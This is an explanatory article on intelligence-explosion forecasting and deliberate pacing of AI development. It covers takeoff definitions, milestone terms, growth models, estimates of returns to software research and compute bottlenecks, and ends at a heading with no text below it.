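# When could superintelligence arrive if AI development is deliberately slowed?

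## What do "intelligence explosion", "slow takeoff" and "deliberate pacing" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Many forecasters think it would end in artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They disagree about when the explosion would begin and whether it would take weeks, months or years. Since the summer of 2026, company heads, researchers and legislators have proposed deliberately slowing AI development, which people in the field call pacing.

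The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

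The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. However, the argument leaves out how fast machines would improve. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will produce a successor, but we don't know how much better the successor will be or how long the work will take. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could become very slow or stop.

### The milestones

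Good's machine surpasses humans at everything from the start. Forecasters today start the clock earlier, because an AI system only has to be good at AI research in order to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the route into milestones, and other writers have taken up its names for them. The wording for the first comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and for the second from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In order, they are:

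- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

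A researcher differs from a coder mostly in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets an exact test for each milestone. An Automated Coder must match the company's human coders while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The *AI Futures Model* describes its step from research skill to general ability as very rough, so its dates for the last two milestones are less reliable than its date for the Automated Coder.

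Two forecasts of "superintelligence" can easily concern different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word for AI that can fully automate AI research (a SAR) or even do all digital tasks (a TED-AI). Neither is superintelligence under the AI Futures Project's definitions. His probability may therefore seem to conflict with someone else's probability of ASI when the two are for different events. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the wider debate, in which people also give dates for the first large physical impact, a visible AI takeover, and the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

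Even a single term can change meaning between forecasts. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from April 2025, defined a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as an AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. By the end of that year, the AI Futures Project required a SAR only to match the best researchers. The newer definition is easier to meet, which explains part of any difference between old and new SAR dates.

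### Start, length and delay

A timeline is a forecast of the date at which some milestone arrives. Takeoff is the stretch between AI that automates coding or research and superintelligence; the AI Futures Project usually counts it from AC to ASI. When takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate questions, and a deliberate slowdown adds a further quantity, the time that people choose to add. In the simplest bookkeeping,

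arrival of superintelligence = start of takeoff + length of takeoff if nobody intervenes + delay by choice.

The numbers in this table are invented and are nobody's forecast.

| Case | Automated Coder arrives | Length if nobody intervenes | Delay by choice | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, slow takeoff | January 2028 | 4 years | none | January 2032 |
| Late start, fast takeoff | January 2036 | 6 months | none | July 2036 |
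| Early start, fast takeoff held back | January 2028 | 6 months | 3½ years | January 2032 |

The slow takeoff in the top row reaches superintelligence four and a half years before the fast takeoff in the row below, only because it starts much earlier. The top and bottom rows end on the same day, but for different reasons.

The terms of the sum probably affect one another, but forecasters disagree about the direction. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions govern progress before and after coding is automatic. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is not sure this is right. He suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* likewise treats slow takeoff as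 more likely on short timelines than on long ones (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do almost everything). If Kokotajlo is right, computing power that accumulates during a deliberate slowdown, known as a compute overhang, could also speed up progress afterwards, in which case a one-year halt would postpone superintelligence by less than a year.

### What "slow" has meant

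In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Later debates usually use the economic definition that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes both definitions.

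Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than ordinary economic growth. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it has to grow at about 19% a year, and to double in one year, at 100%. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one around the beginning of farming, where the records are sparse, and one between 4000 and 3000 BC. A takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow" one would therefore have no known precedent in the last five thousand years.

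However, output is an indirect measure of AI, so gradual technical progress can fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Because the AI part starts tiny, it may grow steadily faster for years and barely affect total output until it is close to transforming everything, at which point output jumps. The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the post. He expected world growth to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from having much economic effect. On that view, there would be no four-year doubling to serve as a warning.

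The word "slow" has also caused confusion. Christiano argued that weaker AI would already have transformed the world before superintelligence arrived, so a slow takeoff means more impact, sooner. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this graphically, with the curve for slow takeoff above the curve for fast takeoff at every point. Yudkowsky objected that this works only if both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, and he would draw the slow curve reaching its peak later. I think they are making different comparisons more than they are disagreeing about facts.

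 The blog's drawing holds the arrival date fixed, and Yudkowsky's lets it move.

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff. Raemon long thought "slow" meant "longer in calendar time", but Christiano's supporters meant "smooth", and Raemon expects policymakers to make the same mistake. Only calendar time matters for estimating an arrival date, and in that sense a slow takeoff lasts years and a fast one weeks or months.

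In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how long takeoff would last instead of calling it slow or fast. He measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. He gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years. The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If he measures instead from AI that can automate 20% of AI research to AI that can automate all of it, the chance falls to about 30%, though his forecast of events is the same. He expects AI to automate its own field ahead of the wider economy, so AI research would already be moving faster by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

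### Slow by nature and slow by choice

A takeoff may last years because of technical limits. For example, ideas may get harder to find, or researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more computing power. A takeoff may also last years because people deliberately slow it, as in the bottom row of the table. Unlike a technical limit, an agreement to slow down depends on companies choosing to follow it.

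Proposals to slow AI development vary greatly in strength. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for more that September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up, but added that "Progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a stop or a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must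 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

These plans describe what people want to happen, not what they expect. Forecasters often assume that no such plan will succeed. Lifland and colleagues, for example, give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Any deliberate delay would have to be added to dates like theirs.

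### Effective compute and the kinds of explosion

AI improves both because companies use more computing power ("compute") and because they use it better. Forecasters combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms.

If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples with no new chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that as of March 2025 training compute was growing around 4.5 times a year and algorithms were adding a gain of roughly 3 times a year, for a combined growth of about 13.5 times a year. At those rates, a company that could not add computing power to its training runs but kept improving its algorithms would have 9 times the effective compute after two years, compared with about 180 times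 if both kept growing. These figures date from before AI did much of the research. Forecasters also have to estimate separately how much effective compute a given milestone needs, for instance from how much AI speeds up programmers.

An intelligence explosion can run on software alone, with AI systems finding better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. A company can copy a new algorithm to all its machines almost at once, so this kind of explosion could be over in months. AI 2027's takeoff forecast focuses on this kind. If software gains run out, AI might still speed up progress by designing better chips, but existing factories would have to make them before anyone could use them. An explosion that needs more chip factories is slower still, because it also requires buildings, machinery and electricity.

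One kind of intelligence explosion can turn into another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that hardware research and production have longer lead times than software, but thinks automating them might make a substantial difference within a year. He therefore considers superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder more likely than the group's model predicts. Which kind of explosion is possible matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a halt to new chips would block an explosion that depends on better hardware or more factories, but a software explosion could continue in existing data centres as long as each improvement in the algorithms helped to find the next one quickly enough.

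## Could AI that does AI research improve itself at an accelerating rate?

If AI does AI research, a company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The larger workforce can then look for the next improvement without the company hiring people or building data centres. This is the main argument for a fast takeoff. However, researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but this doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because each round of improvement may help the next round less.

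### A model of the feedback loop

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI research labour a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant δ sets the overall speed, and the exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 40%, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that the field could make only once: removing duplicated text from training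 data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it and the stock of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, each gain in efficiency makes the next gain come faster, so progress accelerates. Progress continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

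In the following example, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | β | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | just under 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |

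When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit within about 20½ months, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so physical limits must eventually slow the doublings and stop them. How far efficiency can rise has little effect on when the company reaches the limit, but a much larger effect on how capable the AI is by then. If efficiency can rise only 16-fold, the company reaches the limit after about 15 months, and if it can rise a millionfold, after about 20½ months, ignoring any slowdown as it nears the limit.

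### Current estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, bases one estimate on computer chess because few other kinds of software have such frequent records of progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives further estimates, also for Epoch AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) gives another, for the research organisation Forethought. The figures below are from a comparison by Tadepalli.

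| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that result depends heavily on how Ho and Whitfill measured research effort, which they did by counting published papers on language processing. Counting these papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a way of wiring networks that language model developers took from computer vision. It also assumes that each paper represents the same amount of research, although much of the work at AI companies is training models and never becomes a paper.

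Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure of research effort, using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff numbers grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and spending by a factor of about 3.7. They estimate that software efficiency tripled each year. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The change of measure halved the estimate for language models, taking it from above the threshold to below it. The new measure is also incomplete, because it omits outside research that OpenAI benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

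The model itself may also fail in an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, although some discoveries have to follow others and experiments take time.

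### Would computing power hold back AI researchers?

Experiments also need chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests, however many AI researchers it has. But good researchers can get by with fewer tests by choosing experiments more carefully, or by trying an idea on a small model before training a large one.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible will raise its ratio of computing power to staff by σ%. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in a fixed proportion, much as a delivery firm needs one van per driver. Extra researchers then add nothing without extra computing power.

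Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a software-only explosion is possible for different values of σ:

- If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for the fixed stock of chips, and the condition is still that r exceeds 1.
- If σ equals 1, extra labour always helps, but by less and less. The condition becomes r × (1 − γ) > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.
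- If σ is below 1, the stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The ceiling has this effect because, once R stops rising, A^(−β) is the only part of the growth equation that still changes. It falls as A rises unless β is negative. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their view a σ below 1 practically rules out a software-only explosion.

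Even a σ of exactly 1 makes an explosion much harder. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for computing power, r has to exceed 3 for an explosion to occur. The central estimates in the table are all well below 3, though the top ends of two of the ranges exceed it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing power as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. When they used total research computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, high enough for an explosion. When they used the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero,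 which would mean that researchers and experiments have to grow together.

The results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive. As the price of computing power fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But their largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they could not replace those experiments with people. Which estimate of σ is more credible therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

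Some evidence favours the lower value. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed Whitfill and Wu's estimate, which should not have happened if total computing power were the right input. A University of Chicago team tested the same issue in a different way. Its research manager, Josephson, reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help most in large models tend to be those that take the most computing power to find and check.

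However, Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle the dispute. They had no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments, the input whose effect they are trying to measure, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the lower estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

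Past progress is some evidence that σ is not far below 1. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and if companies needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, a shortage of one should already have nearly halted progress. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on large experiments, because the number that a company can run has probably changed much less.

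A σ below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times, though that would fit a year of progress at the old pace into about 12 days, until harder ideas slowed it down. The limit is so sensitive to σ that a modest disagreement about its value can make the difference between a dramatic takeoff and one that is hard to notice. If labour and computing power start with equal weight in the formula, research effort can rise at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times, which is about 30 times for a σ of 0.83, about 3 times for 0.61, and only 2 times for 0.5.

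Ho and Whitfill think we would learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old data. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and measure how much less those with small budgets discover. It could also test how often an algorithm that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests at the scale of the largest models.

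### More researchers or better ones

The models discussed so far treat AI progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers. This can give absurd results. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli makes the same point about people, noting that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

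Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up by the tasks that humans must do. The company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

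Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 in research staff, which gives 1.07. (These are logarithmic rates, in which 0.69 a year means doubling every year.)

The capability estimate is less direct, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. After removing the part of this growth that came from larger training runs,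 Tadepalli calculates a return of 3.45 for capability. This assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research, although they have clearer goals and automatic scoring.

Both returns exceed 1 but are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

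Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. One study in Tadepalli's sample estimated a rate of 1.17 a year from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another retrained old model designs with and without later inventions. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain, or 0.09 a year, was independent of the size of the training run. Dividing each rate by the same growth in staff gives returns of 1.36 and 0.10. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, much of what looks like software progress happened because training runs were growing, and that progress might fade if the stock of chips stopped growing.

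A return of 1.07 would not produce a fast takeoff by itself. In the simple model from the start of this section, with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take about 49 months if r were 1.07, compared with 60 months if r were 1. Each doubling would be only slightly shorter than the last, so the first few years would look much like steady growth. To complete ten doublings in under two years, the company would need a much higher r or a much shorter first doubling.

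In Tadepalli's model, any limit on AI development that held the return for efficiency at or below 1 would prevent an explosion, however fast capability grew. This would require cutting the return by about 6% at the central estimate and about 60% at the top of Tadepalli's range, 2.52. At the bottom of the range, no cut would be needed.

The model leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It has no limit on computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also assumes that AI never takes over all of AI research, and it counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency. These two assumptions may make an explosion look harder. The AI Futures Project's forecasts give this skill, which they call "research taste", a large role.

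### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain helped immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It can be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better way of training, or decades for a new technology for making chips.

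If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because a company can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. A singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many complete after four years. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

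Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. The path Ord finds plausible starts with steady exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as the technology nears its limits.

However, a minimum generation time may not delay superintelligence by much. In the example with an r of 2, suppose that every round lasts at least a month and at most doubles software efficiency. The first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, then take about 22 months instead of 20. Thirty doublings, a roughly billionfold gain, take about 42 months instead of 20½. Nobody knows which gain is closer to what superintelligence needs.

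Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither prove that an explosion will continue nor rule one out. Even if r is above 1 today, it may fall below 1 after another hundredfold gain, or the reverse. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would be alarming but would not by itself point to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, to help show how much further the rounds can shrink. Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

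### Forethought's estimates of speed and size

How much an explosion achieves depends on its top speed and on how far software can improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, so effective training compute would double roughly every day instead of about every three months. In the example with an r of 2, doublings would become that short after efficiency had risen about 33,000-fold. Forethought adds that technical limits and human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum lower.

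Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen once AI can do all AI research, using many combinations of the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time. A year of progress here means what the field recently achieved in a year from better software and more chips combined.

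These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses they are based on. One reader of the paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and that the paper did not justify its estimate of how much researchers duplicate each other's work. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. The wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, does at least reflect how little the data can rule out.

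Whether three years of progress could fit into one may depend as much on the starting speed as on r. In early 2025, effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is roughly a 2,500-fold gain, or a little over 11 doublings. Software efficiency alone was doubling about every seven and a half months. With r at 2, software progress could produce the whole gain within a year if it started at about twice that pace. With r at 1, it would have to run at about seven times that pace all year.

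## What could make takeoff slow even if nobody holds it back?

Most people who expect a slow takeoff accept that AI helps build better AI, but they doubt that the help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, or broad enough to produce superintelligence soon after AI takes over AI research. The term "recursive self-improvement" obscures this disagreement. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or to let AI improve without people. The paper therefore asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which a company may not achieve even if AI makes its work much faster.

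### Is the feedback too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, asks in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) whether progress would run away even if AI did all of the research. He estimates from current data that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

To illustrate such a weak loop, suppose researchers improve a model by 10 points on some scale, and the better model helps them gain 2 more. Those 2 points lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. The feedback adds a quarter to the original gain and then dies out. This loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, because the first 10 points would have to lead to another 10. A loop ten times too weak would add only about 11%.

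*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons for thinking takeoff could be slow. OpenAI's data show AI doing only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last one did, and companies need exponentially more computing power and money to keep progress at the same pace. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

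Later evidence counts against Naam's point about acceleration. Less than two months after Naam's essay, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has accelerated. But they find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last, which supports Naam's argument about diminishing returns. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only as moderate evidence for an explosion. An explosion requires the loop to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and Anthropic's stock was growing.

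Naam's figure is also far from most other estimates. If he measures the loop the same way as the researchers who estimate r, it corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, while the central estimates for chess, computer vision and language models range from 0.83 to 1.89. It matches the lowest return in Tadepalli's sample, 0.10, but that estimate excludes gains that depend on larger training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that including those gains makes an explosion look more likely than it is, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs grow too little in that time to inflate the result much. Only the companies know whether the guess is right, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

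Another reply to Naam is that AI could add far more researchers than the field has ever had. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates that thousands of people work at the leading edge of AI today and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions. GovAI thinks this might overcome diminishing returns, though it calls the evidence preliminary. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many AI agents working in parallel would raise capabilities so dramatically. The exponent λ in the growth equation represents this issue, because a million agents help much less if they duplicate each other's work.

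Naam predicts no explosion "anytime soon", but he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Smith is agnostic about an explosion and thinks AI in 2040 will look godlike with or without one. If Smith is right, superintelligence could still arrive within 15 years as companies keep buying chips, even if Naam is right about the explosion.

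Naam's estimate would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, an AI company's software improved faster and faster while its computing power for research stayed flat. No company is likely to stop buying chips to run this test, so researchers would have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from new chips. They already disagree about this for Anthropic.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly argued in March that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He also found it unclear which tasks models would master that year outside coding and operating computers through text commands. Doubts about the self-improvement loop can easily turn into doubts about the models, as his did. By the autumn, an OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Models can clearly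 improve faster than a sceptic expects, but this is little evidence of whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

### The tasks that people still do

Economists often compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. When a machine speeds up most steps of a job, the remaining steps take up more and more of the total time, and further speed on the automated steps hardly matters. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster than people, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

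overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days and AI automates 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, people still need 10 days for theirs, so the project goes at most 10 times faster. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
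|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

With half the work automated, making AI a hundred times faster raises the overall speed by only about a tenth. Automating the last 1% of the work, in contrast, raises the speed-up from 91 times to 1,000 times. A shortage of computing power for experiments can limit the overall speed in the same way, which is why *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls the argument about chips the economists' version of this argument.

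Automation of Anthropic's research is far from complete but is advancing quickly. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The true effect may be larger, since AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. But the share was only 1% five months earlier, and if it kept rising at anything like that rate, people would soon have little left to do.

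GovAI thinks the feedback loop could overcome tasks that are hard to automate. Better AI can take over more tasks, and the table shows that each one matters more than the last. The weak-link argument therefore predicts a later explosion, and perhaps a more sudden one. Research would speed up modestly while people still held up the work, then very quickly once AI took over the last few tasks. If some essential task always had to be done by people, their speed would limit how fast research could go, and there would be no explosion.

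The remaining tasks are probably harder than average, since companies automate the easy ones first. If the automated share of work at Anthropic or OpenAI climbs quickly to 80% or 90% and then stops rising, the economists will have a strong case. Their case would be much weaker if, by late 2028, a company reported a full cycle of research, from the idea to training a better model, in which no step had to wait for a person.

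Economists also apply the argument to the whole economy, where construction, regulation and personal services could hold back growth long after AI has automated office work. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how the two groups still disagree about AI's economic effects even when both have an incentive to find common ground. The economy-wide argument mostly concerns what superintelligence does after it arrives, because a shortage of nurses or plumbers would not stop AI companies from finishing the research needed to build it.

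### Does AI research depend on rare ideas?

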